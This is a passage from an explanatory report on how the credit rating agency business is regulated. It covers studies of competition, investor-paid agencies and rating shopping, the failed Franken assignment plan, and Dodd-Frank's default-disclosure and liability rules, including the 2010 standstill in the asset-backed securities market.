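| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

So competition seems to have damaged rank-ordering as well as calibration. The default figures are the least certain of these results because they come from a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 defaults.

The study depends on Fitch's share being unrelated to the quality of the companies. If Fitch grew fastest in industries whose companies were getting safer, ratings there would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits, its debt or the number of ratings it needed. Only one of the 25 relationships they tested was even weakly significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

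S&P and Moody's tended to give lower ratings to the bonds that Fitch also rated, perhaps because disappointed issuers wanted another opinion. Fitch was therefore selecting companies with worse ratings, not better ones, which would make the measured effect of competition too small. Fitch also did not seem to prefer industries where defaults were hard to predict, since company accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where its share was high.

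As a further check, Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from 1995 data alone, which later events could not influence. They assumed that its share in every industry would move in a straight line to about 35% by 2006. Fitch would then gain 30 points in an industry where it started at 5%, but only 10 in one where it started at 25%. The estimated effect on ratings was larger with the predicted shares, though the two researchers advise trusting its direction more than its size.

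The result is still disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different correction for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

Evidence from other markets is mixed too. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips of insurance companies' ratings, in which S&P's entry improved on the information that a single agency, A.M. Best, had provided. A second agency may add more information than a third. The effect may also depend on which competitor grows. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did. It is therefore too broad to conclude that more competition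 inflates ratings, but there is even less support for the hope that competition alone would cure inflation.

### Agencies paid by investors

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) takes a more direct approach, comparing Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default.

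Some of that slowness is deliberate, because Moody's prefers stable ratings, but its ratings still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for this preference. Rapid Ratings also had higher accuracy ratios, which measure how well ratings rank companies by their risk of default. The ratio is 1 if every company that defaults had a lower rating than every company that survives, and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance.

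This is evidence that an investor-paid agency can do better, but two agencies differ in much more than who pays them. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid ones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the payment model can't explain the differences between them.

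Investors do not always want strict ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors whose capital requirements depend on ratings.

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that the alternatives are no better. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) notes that even among RMBS and CDOs, debt with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. That is true, but it shows only that the ratings ranked debt in order of risk, which they can do even when they are inflated.

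The 1974 comparison is the best evidence on how issuer payment affects ratings, because it follows one agency through the change and uses the same bonds as a benchmark. It suggests that issuer payment raises ratings by a fifth of a category, which is far too little to explain what happened to mortgage CDOs.

### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Economists have proposed several reasons why the same payment model could be nearly harmless in one market and destructive in another. The simplest applies even if every agency is honest.

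In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that each agency makes an unbiased estimate and that the issuer decides which ratings to publish. Suppose a bond deserves a BBB and three agencies assess it independently. Each is equally likely to rate it a notch too low, correctly, or a notch too high. Each agency is right on average, but the issuer publishes only the highest of the three ratings.

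There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations. The published rating, which is the highest of the three, is a notch too low only if all three agencies are too low, which happens in one combination. In seven others, at least one agency is right and none is too high, so the published rating is correct. In the remaining 19, at least one agency is too high, so the published rating is a notch too high. On average, the published rating is therefore too high by (19 − 1) ÷ 27, or two thirds of a notch.

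Now suppose the security is more complicated, so that each agency's rating is equally likely to be two notches too low, right, or two notches too high. The agencies are still unbiased, but the issuer gains twice as much by choosing among them.

| Agencies consulted | Average inflation, simple bond | Average inflation, complex security |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 notches | 0 notches |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.89 |
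| Three | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Rating shopping is therefore most harmful when agencies disagree. All three agencies would give a very simple bond nearly the same rating, and the issuer might as well publish them all to reassure investors. Shopping also depends on buyers not correcting for it. Investors who knew that the published rating was the best of three could subtract two thirds of a notch, but a regulation that refers to "BBB" applies to the published rating without that correction.

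This mechanism cannot easily explain the Fitch results. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a poor rating, though it may be able to postpone one. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that issuers of corporate bonds often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. As the theory predicts, the effects were strongest for complex bonds. Bonds with ratings that were biased upward were more likely to default, but investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields.

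Issuers of structured finance have much more freedom to shop for ratings. An agency cannot rate a pool of loans from public accounts alone, and an issuer that dislikes the agency's preliminary view can withhold the data needed for a rating.

### When reputation stops working

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models rating agencies that are willing to lie. Some buyers in the model take ratings at face value, while others recognize when ratings are inflated.

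In a simplified version, let *F* be the fee for an inflated rating, *R* the future profit that the agency would lose if buyers found out, and *p* the chance that they do. Inflating the rating is profitable if *F* is greater than *p* × *R*. With a fee of $1 million and $10 million in future profit to lose, it is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%.

*F* rises when buyers trust ratings, because they pay more for a highly rated security and the issuer can share some of that gain with the agency. A boom lowers *p*, because few debts default. Competition can lower *R*. If the agency expects a newcomer to take half its future profits anyway, it has only $5 million to lose, and inflating a rating is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%.

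Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation for their results is that S&P and Moody's had less to gain from a good reputation once Fitch could take some of the business it would have brought. Competition may have an effect even before a new agency enters the market. In the model in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026), the threat of entry alone distorts how agencies design their ratings and reduces the effort they put in.

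Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet find in *Rating the Raters* (2009) that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products supply most of the income, an agency with a good enough reputation will inflate its ratings, because buyers believe them and the immediate fees outweigh what it could lose elsewhere. After defaults expose the inflation, the agency has to be strict for a while to win back trust, and then the cycle can repeat.

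Moody's record fits this prediction. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 that linked differences in default rates between equally rated types of debt to the revenue each type brought in. Structured finance, Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, had unusually high default rates. But it was also the newest and hardest debt to rate, so the pattern does not rule out honest mistakes.

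### The Franken amendment

If the trouble starts when an issuer chooses its own judge, one remedy is to let someone else choose. Mathis and colleagues suggested that a central platform should stand between issuers and agencies. In May 2010, the Senate passed a similar plan by Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, as part of its version of Dodd-Frank. It applied only to structured finance and would have worked like this:

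1. The issuer of a new security would ask a board, overseen by the SEC and made up mostly of investors' representatives, for an initial rating.
2. The board would assign a qualified agency. It could do this by lottery, for example, and could take past accuracy into account.
3. The issuer would pay for the rating but could not choose who produced it. It could still buy additional ratings from agencies of its choice.

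In the worked example, the rating from a single agency drawn at random would be right on average, whereas the highest of three ratings is on average two thirds of a notch too high. An assigned agency would also not need to please the issuer to get the job. But if the issuer could buy additional, favourable ratings, some ratings shopping would continue. Agencies would still earn more when more deals went ahead, so the plan would not have removed the reason Frank Raiter suggested for S&P's reluctance to adopt a stricter mortgage model.

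The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the plan with a study and a conditional order to make a rule. The SEC had two years to report on how to assign ratings. It was then to set up an assignment system by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to FindLaw's text of the law, but there was no deadline for the rule. The system would be Franken's unless the SEC decided that an alternative would serve investors and the public better.

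The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) estimated that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings. Assigning ratings to agencies could have let smaller ones enter this market without competing for issuers' favour. The SEC asked the public to judge the plan by seven criteria from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, including independence, accountability, feasibility and market acceptance.

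The Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, called the assigned-ratings system "costly, imperfect, and untested" and wanted market participants to decide whether a security needed a rating at all. The Reason Foundation's *Letter to SEC Regarding Assigned Ratings* called the idea well-intentioned but highly vulnerable to unintended consequences. Congress had already told the SEC to consider one such risk, moral hazard, since investors might treat an officially assigned rating as a government guarantee and take less care.

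A pure lottery would also give a careless agency as much work as a careful one. Rewarding accuracy would fix this, but the board would need a reliable way to measure it. Defaults on highly rated debt may take years to appear, so an agency could collect many assignments before anyone knew whether its ratings were good. This objection seems stronger than the complaint that the plan was untested, which a trial on one type of security could have answered.

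SEC staff delivered their report on December 18, 2012, about five months late. It gave the SEC three options, according to the law firm Orrick's summary at the time: create an assignment system, find other ways to pay agencies for accuracy, or strengthen an existing rule, 17g-5. That rule gives agencies the issuer did not hire access to the data on a structured finance deal so that they can publish their own ratings. The staff did not choose an option. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012), they wanted more research before a decision and recommended a public discussion.

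The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on May 14, 2013, with a panel on each option, but did not adopt an assignment rule afterward. The law let the SEC decide whether a rule was necessary and set no deadline, so the SEC never had to show that Franken's plan was worse than the existing system. Its main Dodd-Frank rules for rating agencies, adopted in 2014, left the choice of agency with the issuer. Two SEC advisory committees were reviewing payment models again in 2020, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, but issuers of structured finance still choose and pay the agencies that rate their debt.

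## The rule that agencies publish their default record

Congress left issuers free to choose who rated their debt, but it tried to make the agencies' mistakes easier to see. Defenders of the issuer-pays model argue that reputation keeps agencies honest, which it can do only if investors can find out which agencies were wrong. Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make registered agencies publish their records in a form that investors could compare. The figures are now far more consistent, but they are much more useful for checking whether an agency ranks borrowers correctly than for checking whether its ratings are too high.

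### Disclosure before Dodd-Frank

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 already required agencies to report their performance over the short, medium and long term when they registered, and to update the figures every year. Agencies reported the figures in Exhibit 1 of Form NRSRO, the public registration form. According to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), which contains its main Dodd-Frank rules for the agencies, the original form did not prescribe a method of calculation. Commenters had opposed a standard method because agencies rate debt in different ways. In 2009 the SEC began to require default rates for each class of debt over one, three and ten years, but it still let agencies choose how to calculate them.

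Agencies also had to publish some rating histories, which list the successive ratings of a particular borrower or security. One rule covered a random 10% of issuer-paid ratings in any class where the agency had at least 500 of them. Another covered every rating first issued on or after June 26, 2007, so it excluded the mortgage securities of 2005 and 2006.

In September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank became law, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that investors could not use these figures to compare agencies, partly because the agencies measured different years. Some took a single group, such as every company they rated at the end of 2006, and counted how many had defaulted by the end of 2009. Others did this for many three-year periods, such as every one since 1981, and published the average.

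Suppose two agencies gave identical ratings, and the debt they rated BBB defaulted at rates of 0.5%, 0.5% and 3.5% in three successive periods. An agency that used only the latest period would report 3.5%, while one that averaged all three would report 1.5%. The GAO considered both methods valid but said they "do not yield comparable information".

Agencies also defined default differently, so one with a narrow definition could report fewer defaults on the same debt. Structured finance counted as a single class, which mixed home-loan securities with those backed by car loans or credit cards. The rating histories were also hard to compare. If two agencies each publish a random 10% of their ratings, only about 1% of the bonds they both rate will appear in both samples. The GAO found that the published histories sometimes lacked the data needed to follow a rating from start to finish.

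### What Congress ordered and the SEC adopted

Section 932 required agencies to publish figures free on their websites. The figures had to be comparable between agencies and clear to investors with different levels of expertise. They had to cover a range of years and types of rating, including withdrawn ratings.

The SEC proposed its rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. The 2006 act still prohibited the SEC from regulating how agencies determine ratings, so it standardized how they measure the ratings' performance. The new version of Exhibit 1 took effect on January 1, 2015.

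Exhibit 1 now consists of *transition and default matrices*, which are tables showing what later happened to the debts in each grade. Companies, insurers and other financial institutions each have one set. Government debt has three sets, for national governments, US public finance and public finance elsewhere. Structured finance has seven, including separate ones for RMBS, CDOs and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are backed by loans on commercial property. Each set has tables for one, three and ten years, so an agency that rates every category publishes 39 tables.

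To produce a three-year table for companies that ends in December 2024, an agency does the following:

1. It lists every company that it rated on December 31, 2021, leaving out those it already considered to be in default.
2. It sorts the companies by notch and prints the number in each.
3. It gives each company exactly one of five outcomes: the same rating at the end of the period, a different rating, default, paid off, or withdrawn for another reason.
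4. It converts the outcomes to percentages of the starting number, so that every row adds up to 100%.

The starting group is fixed, so a company that the agency first rated in 2022 does not appear. Each company counts once, however many bonds it has issued. The agency uses its rating of the company as a whole or, if there isn't one, its rating of the company's senior unsecured debt. The SEC first proposed counting every bond, but agencies objected that a company with many bonds would distort the results. In structured finance, every rated tranche still counts separately, so one bad pool of loans can produce several defaults.

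Some commenters wanted averages over many periods, either in place of figures for the latest period or alongside them. The SEC chose the latest period alone because it is simpler and shows recent performance more clearly. Agencies that also calculate averages can publish them elsewhere and link to them from Exhibit 1. The drawback is that all three tables end on the same day. A company that was rated throughout and defaulted in 2024 appears as a default in the one-year, three-year and ten-year tables, so the tables are not independent tests of the agency.

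### What counts as a default

An agency must record a default if any of these things happened during the period:

- The borrower failed to pay interest or principal on time, allowing for any grace period in the terms of the debt.
- The security's principal was written down or suffered a similar loss.
- The agency itself classified the debt as being in default.

The SEC added the second test after S&P pointed out a gap in the original proposal. In many securitizations, the trust owes investors only what it collects from borrowers. If borrowers stop paying, investors lose money even though the trust has not missed a payment it owed. Without the second test, some failed mortgage securities might never have counted as defaults.

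The third test, which uses each agency's own definition of default, was less popular. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said it would defeat the aim of uniform data. The SEC answered that an agency's definition could only add to the defaults counted under the first two tests. The Canadian agency DBRS had the opposite worry, that a standard definition came "dangerously close" to regulating the ratings themselves. But the definition applies only to the published statistics, and agencies can use another one when they rate debt.

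A default counts even if the agency later upgrades the debt or withdraws the rating. The SEC explained why with a hypothetical example in which 144 of 3,600 BBB ratings default within ten years, a rate of 4%. If only the final status counted, the agency could withdraw 100 of those 144 ratings after the defaults and report a rate of about 1.2%.

### A table from Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) has a ten-year table for 1,138 companies that the agency rated at the end of 2014. The original has a column for every possible rating at the end of 2024, but the version below combines those columns and shows five of the grades.

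| Rating at end of 2014 | Companies | Still rated at end of 2024 | Defaulted | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB- | 49 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| B+ | 60 | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| B | 50 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| B- | 39 | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| CCC | 21 | 19% | 33% | 48% |

Egan-Jones rated 50 companies B at the end of 2014. Ten years later, 21 of them still had a rating, five had defaulted, and Egan-Jones had withdrawn its ratings of the other 24.

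The table shows that the ratings carried some information, because CCC companies defaulted about three times as often as B companies. It includes too few defaults to show whether Egan-Jones ranked neighbouring grades correctly. BB- companies defaulted slightly more often than B+ companies, although their higher rating implies they should have defaulted less often. But each group had only six defaults, and two fewer among the BB- companies would have reversed the order.

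The withdrawn column is a bigger problem, since it contains about half the companies in the table.

### How withdrawn ratings can hide failures

Agencies have good reasons to withdraw ratings. The SEC mentions borrowers that stop paying the agency to monitor them, and agencies that no longer want to spend money on ratings the borrower never requested. The withdrawn column also includes companies that repaid all their bonds and no longer need a rating, because the "paid off" outcome applies only to individual securities.

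But a company in trouble also has a reason to stop paying for a rating that is about to fall. If the agency withdraws the rating in March and the company defaults in June, the table shows a withdrawal and no default. The SEC's rule covers withdrawals made after a default, but not those made shortly before one.

The Egan-Jones table shows how much this could matter. Of the 149 companies in the three B grades, 17 defaulted, 52 were still rated at the end and 80 lost their ratings, so the true default rate depends on what happened to those 80.

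| Assumption about the 80 withdrawn companies | Default rate for all 149 |
|---|---|
| None defaulted | 11% |
| They defaulted as often as the other 69 | 25% |
| All defaulted | 65% |

The first and last assumptions are very unlikely, but even the range from 11% to 25% is too wide for a reader to conclude much about the ratings. Nothing in the table suggests that Egan-Jones withdrew ratings to hide defaults, but a reader can't rule it out either.

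Withdrawals can also make ratings look more stable. In the SEC's hypothetical example, 37% of BBB ratings fall to speculative grade within ten years. The agency could reduce that figure to about 26% by withdrawing 400 of the ratings before the period ends.

The SEC asked whether agencies should have to track borrowers after withdrawing their ratings. Moody's and S&P opposed this, and the SEC did not require it. Moody's conceded that it could not be confident its statistics included all defaults among withdrawn ratings, because it did not monitor them. It also argued that compulsory monitoring might amount to regulating its rating procedures. That argument seems weak, since an agency could record later defaults without rating the company again. Missed payments on public bonds usually become known quickly, so tracking them for a year or two should not be very expensive.

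### Small groups

A table with no defaults may mean only that the agency rated very few borrowers, not that its ratings were good. In *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics*, the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR) lists seven financial institutions that it rated AAA at the end of 2021, all of which were still AAA three years later. It also lists 16 companies rated AA+ at the start of the period, none of which defaulted.

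To see how much this proves, suppose that each borrower has the same chance *p* of defaulting and that defaults are independent. The chance that a single borrower survives is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean record would be a surprise. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

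*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Borrowers, none of which defaulted | 95% upper bound on the default rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 328 | 0.91% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

JCR's record for its seven AAA institutions therefore rules out only default rates above 35%, and its record for 16 AA+ companies rules out only those above 17%. Both bounds are higher than the 12.41% three-year default rate for B companies in S&P's figures. Plenty of other evidence about large Japanese companies suggests that JCR's best borrowers were safer than that, but the table alone is not enough to distinguish an excellent rating from a poor one.

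Ruling out a default rate above 0.91%, S&P's three-year rate for BBB companies, would take 328 borrowers without a default. Showing that AAA debt defaults less than 0.1% of the time would take nearly 3,000. The formula also favors the agencies by assuming that defaults are independent, because seven financial institutions in the same country provide less evidence than seven unrelated borrowers would.

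DBRS warned the SEC about this problem during the rulemaking. It argued that dividing structured finance into seven groups would leave many tables nearly empty, and that using only the latest period would make the results more volatile, especially for agencies with fewer ratings. The SEC replied that the tables would show how many ratings each percentage was based on. Careful readers can use those counts to see which percentages rest on few ratings, but they still have no more evidence to judge the agency by.

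New agencies are at the greatest disadvantage. A small agency may be more accurate than Moody's, but it could need many years to collect enough defaults to prove it, and it cannot publish a full ten-year table until it has rated that type of debt for ten years. Publishing results therefore does less than one might hope to help investors reward a better competitor.

### Why the tables cannot show whether ratings are too high

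The grades also come without stated default probabilities, which would weaken the tables even for a very large agency with no withdrawn ratings.

Egan-Jones defines a B rating as "a lower level of creditworthiness with higher sensitivity to evolving credit conditions". A ten-year default rate of 11% fits that description, but so would 25% or 40%. If the agency had stated in 2014 that it expected about a quarter of its B companies to default within ten years, readers could compare that forecast with the table and ask why the two differed. JCR's definition of AA, at the other end of the scale, is also vague, promising "a very high level of certainty" that the borrower will pay.

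Readers can therefore use the tables to test rank-ordering but not calibration. In its comments to the SEC, S&P accepted the proposed method of calculating default rates, but said that agencies that do not define their ratings by target default rates are better judged by how well they rank borrowers. It suggested using the Gini coefficient, which is equivalent to the accuracy ratio that researchers use to compare agencies. This would be a fair test of what S&P promises, but an agency could pass it with inflated ratings.

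The SEC staff's 2012 *Credit Rating Standardization Study* recommended no further action on tying grades to default probabilities, and the 2014 rules left the idea out. The rules require agencies to define every symbol clearly in Exhibit 1, but a definition in words is enough.

Fixed probabilities are open to reasonable objections. Defaults rise in every recession, so an agency held to a fixed annual default rate would have to downgrade thousands of borrowers at once and upgrade them again in the recovery. Investors who can hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell at the worst time. A regulator that chose the probabilities would also come close to deciding what the ratings mean, which the 2006 act does not allow.

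However, these objections apply mainly to a single scale imposed by the government. An agency could publish its own expected range of default rates for each grade, both for normal times and for a severe recession, and keep its ratings stable as the economy moved between the two. The SEC's tables would then show whether it had been right. S&P already publishes past default rates, so it would mainly be adding a commitment about future ones.

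Without such forecasts, investors can still compare debts that have the same rating. The Consumer Federation of America asked the SEC to make agencies present their results so that the public could compare different kinds of debt with the same rating. The SEC declined to change its proposal but said, correctly, that the new tables would make such comparisons much easier. Before 2015 an investor might not have been able to separate an agency's RMBS results from those for its other structured finance ratings, which agencies must now report in separate tables.

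Agencies' reviews of their own performance tend to emphasize rank-ordering and stability. KBRA (2026), for example, reported in April that its ratings from 2011 to 2025 had "generally performed in accordance with their definitions", because investment-grade ratings were more stable than speculative-grade ones. More than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA kept that rating over one year. But a rating can be stable and still be wrong. Most AAA mortgage securities had very stable ratings until the middle of 2007.

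KBRA's study also includes unpublished ratings, which outsiders cannot question when the agency issues them. Callahan (2025) notes in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* that agencies are issuing more and more of these ratings.

### Individual rating histories

Exhibit 1 gives only totals, so the SEC also expanded the duty to publish individual rating histories. It ended the 10% sample and extended the other rule to every rating outstanding in June 2012, three years before the changes took effect, or issued later.

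Each history starts with the first rating, or the rating in force when the record begins, and lists every later upgrade, downgrade, default and withdrawal. For each change, the agency gives the date, the new rating, the type of debt and, where available, a standard code identifying the borrower or security. Agencies publish the histories in a machine-readable format, so researchers can combine the records of several agencies and calculate their own default rates.

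The rating histories solve some of the problems with Exhibit 1. Researchers can average many periods instead of relying on one, or compare when different agencies downgraded the same bond. They can also identify companies whose ratings an agency withdrew and find out from other sources whether those companies later defaulted. The agency does not have to do this work, but it can no longer prevent others from doing it.

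There are three main limits on what agencies must publish:

- **Delay.** They can wait 12 months before disclosing a change to an issuer-paid rating, and 24 months for other ratings. Agencies that live on subscriptions would otherwise have to give away what they sell.
- **Missing years.** The SEC had proposed going back to June 2007, but agencies said that they no longer had some of the data. The final rule went back only three years, so it left out most of the downgrades of the mortgage crisis.
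- **Missing warnings.** The histories do not have to show when an agency confirmed a rating or placed it on watch for a possible change. The SEC dropped this requirement partly because subscribers might be paying for that information.

Agencies complained about the cost. Fitch argued that giving away historical data would reduce its subscription revenue and leave it with less to spend on innovation. DBRS said that, on average, only one person a month looked at its existing rating histories. But that figure is for the old, incomplete data, and one researcher who downloads the whole file can inform many investors.

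### The European repository

In the United States, an investor who wants to compare ten agencies has to collect the tables from ten websites. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has run a central repository since 2012. Agencies send ESMA their ratings data in a standard form, and ESMA calculates the default and transition rates itself. Its European Rating Platform, which opened in 2016, also shows individual ratings.

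The European system is more convenient, and it doesn't leave agencies to calculate their own scores. EU authorities also go further than the SEC in connecting grades with default rates. To decide how much capital banks must hold against rated debt, they sort each agency's grades into six steps, partly by comparing the grades' three-year default rates with fixed benchmarks. If an agency's BBB debt defaulted too often, banks could have to treat its BBB as a lower grade. Outsiders can use the same benchmarks to judge whether an agency's default rates are too high, although the agency still doesn't have to state a forecast.

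### Whether publication has made ratings more accurate

No study appears to isolate the effect of publication on accuracy. Economists have measured how corporate ratings changed after Dodd-Frank, but the act also exposed agencies to more lawsuits and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. The new Exhibit 1 applied to every registered agency from the same date, so there was no similar group of US agencies without it for comparison. Defaults are also slow to appear, and the ten-year tables that end in December 2024 are the first to fall entirely after the new format took effect.

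There is better evidence that disclosure helps outsiders detect bias. Agencies must tell the SEC when certain analysts and managers leave to work for a company that the agency recently rated, and the SEC publishes the reports. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia used 167 of these reports, from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, in a study that the SEC cites in its 2014 rules. They compared the departing analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. In the last five quarters before an analyst left, the gap moved by an average of 0.23 notches in the future employer's favour. Outsiders could not have found this in Exhibit 1, because a shift of a quarter of a notch in a few ratings would be too small to notice in the totals.

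SEC staff write a report on the agencies every year, and the SEC published the latest in April 2026. The law requires the reports to cover competition, transparency and conflicts of interest. They must also summarize the main findings of the staff's examinations, the agencies' responses to any serious deficiencies, and whether the agencies have acted on earlier recommendations (SEC, 2025). These topics all concern how agencies behave, so an agency could satisfy the examiners on every point even if its published tables showed many unexpected defaults.

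Dodd-Frank does give the SEC one power tied to the accuracy of ratings. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a particular type of debt if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In deciding this, it must consider whether the agency's ratings of that debt have been inaccurate over a sustained period. But agencies don't have to say how often they expect each grade to default, so the SEC would first have to decide for itself what counts as inaccurate.

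## The 2010 liability rule and the agencies' refusal

Dodd-Frank ordered agencies to publish their records and also made it easier for investors to sue them. Section 933 eased one of the requirements for bringing a fraud claim over any rating. Section 939G exposed agencies to stricter liability, but only for ratings they allowed issuers to quote in documents registered with the SEC. The agencies refused permission, and section 939G has hardly affected them since.

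### Fraud claims under section 933

Since 1995, an investor's complaint for securities fraud in the US has had to include detailed facts that strongly suggest the defendant lied or was reckless about the truth. Judges dismiss complaints that fall short, usually before the defendant has to hand over any internal documents. This was a serious obstacle to suing rating agencies, because the best evidence of what an analyst believed is often in the agency's email.

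Section 933 gives investors something easier to allege. The complaint can set out facts suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to do either of the following:

- investigate, to a reasonable standard, the facts that its own rating method relied on
- obtain reasonable verification of those facts from competent sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter (the bank that sells the securities)

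Checking a sample can be enough, even if the check falls short of an audit. If an agency's mortgage model uses borrowers' incomes, an investor could allege that the agency checked none of the income figures despite warnings that many were false. The investor would not have to show that the analysts disbelieved their own rating, but would still have to prove that the rating was false or misleading and that it caused the loss. The agency could also still argue that the First Amendment protects its opinions.

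Section 933 also removed a defence. The 1995 law has a "safe harbor" that protects many forward-looking statements, such as a company's profit projections, if they come with suitable warnings. Since 2010 a rating agency's statements have not counted as forward-looking, which is strange because S&P itself defines ratings as forward-looking opinions. But Congress had concluded that agencies do commercial work much like that of auditors and securities analysts, and wanted to hold them to the same standards.

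### Expert liability under section 939G

A company that wants to sell securities to the general public must usually file a registration statement with the SEC, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the issuer, its directors, its underwriters, and any expert, such as an accountant or an engineer, who agreed in writing to be named as the source of part of the statement. To escape liability, experts have to prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for believing what they wrote.

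From 1982 to 2010, the SEC's Rule 436(g) let issuers quote the ratings of registered agencies (NRSROs) without treating those agencies as experts. Other agencies had no exemption, though few investors used their ratings. In October 2009, the SEC's *Concept Release No. 33-9071* questioned whether this difference was still justified.

The SEC published eleven comments on the idea. Employees and consultants of S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS wrote five of them. All five opposed it, and some suggested that agencies might refuse to be quoted. Large investors generally wanted the exemption repealed. Its critics included CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, and the Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds. In July 2010, Congress nullified the exemption, Rule 436(g), with a single sentence in section 939G.

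### The standstill of July 2010

President Obama signed Dodd-Frank on July 21, and section 939G took effect the next day. Moody's, S&P and DBRS had already publicly refused to be quoted in registration statements, and Fitch took the same position.

This left issuers of asset-backed securities with no good option. Regulation AB, the SEC's disclosure rules for such securities, requires issuers to disclose in the prospectus whether the sale depends on a particular rating and, if it does, to name the agency and the minimum rating. Most public deals had such a condition, so leaving the rating out would break Regulation AB, but including it now required the agency's consent. An issuer could drop the condition, but many investors would not buy without a guaranteed rating.

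Ford Motor Credit, which lends to car buyers, and another issuer each reportedly pulled a planned sale of securities backed by car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The whole public market for new asset-backed securities stopped on July 22, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office recounted in a 2011 letter to the SEC's chairman, *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*.

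The standstill lasted a day. Late on July 22, SEC staff replied to a letter that Ford Credit had sent the same day. They promised not to recommend enforcement action against issuers that left ratings out of prospectuses for asset-backed securities. Ford then went ahead with its sale. The relief was due to expire on January 24, 2011, and Meredith Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, described the six months as a transition period for issuers and agencies to prepare to comply with the new law.

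In a second letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), dated November 23, SEC staff noted that the agencies still refused and that registered offerings could not continue without relief. The staff extended the relief "pending further notice". According to American Banker's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*, the American Securitization Forum, a trade group, said that the entire public securitization market would have closed in late January without the extension.

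Throughout the dispute the agencies were willing to rate these deals and take the fees, and objected only to being quoted in the registration statement. Investors could still learn the ratings, because SEC staff had confirmed in July that issuers could put them in a term sheet, a press release or a "free writing prospectus" (a sales document separate from the main prospectus) without the agencies' consent. PwC's *Section 233 Rule 436* (2010) reproduces the staff's answers. Ratings that would once have appeared in the prospectus could now appear in a term sheet, where section 11 did not apply.

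### Why corporate issuers were hardly affected

Cross expected no meaningful effect on the corporate bond market. SEC rules did not require an ordinary company to disclose its rating when it sold bonds, so the company could leave the rating out of the prospectus and let investors look it up.

The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that they needed a rating agency's consent only if they went beyond "issuer disclosure-related ratings information". A company could therefore warn investors that a downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, but it needed the agency's consent to use an A rating to promote its bonds.

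The agencies refused consent in both markets, but only the asset-backed market stopped, because it was the only one where the SEC's rules required issuers to disclose the rating.

### The law from 2010 to 2026

The letters to Ford Credit were "no-action letters," in which SEC staff tell a company how they intend to use their discretion. Such letters do not change any rule, bind the SEC's commissioners, or stop investors from suing. They usually answer one company's question about its own plans. Ford Credit had asked about a single issuer, but the staff's answer covered every issuer of asset-backed securities in the country.

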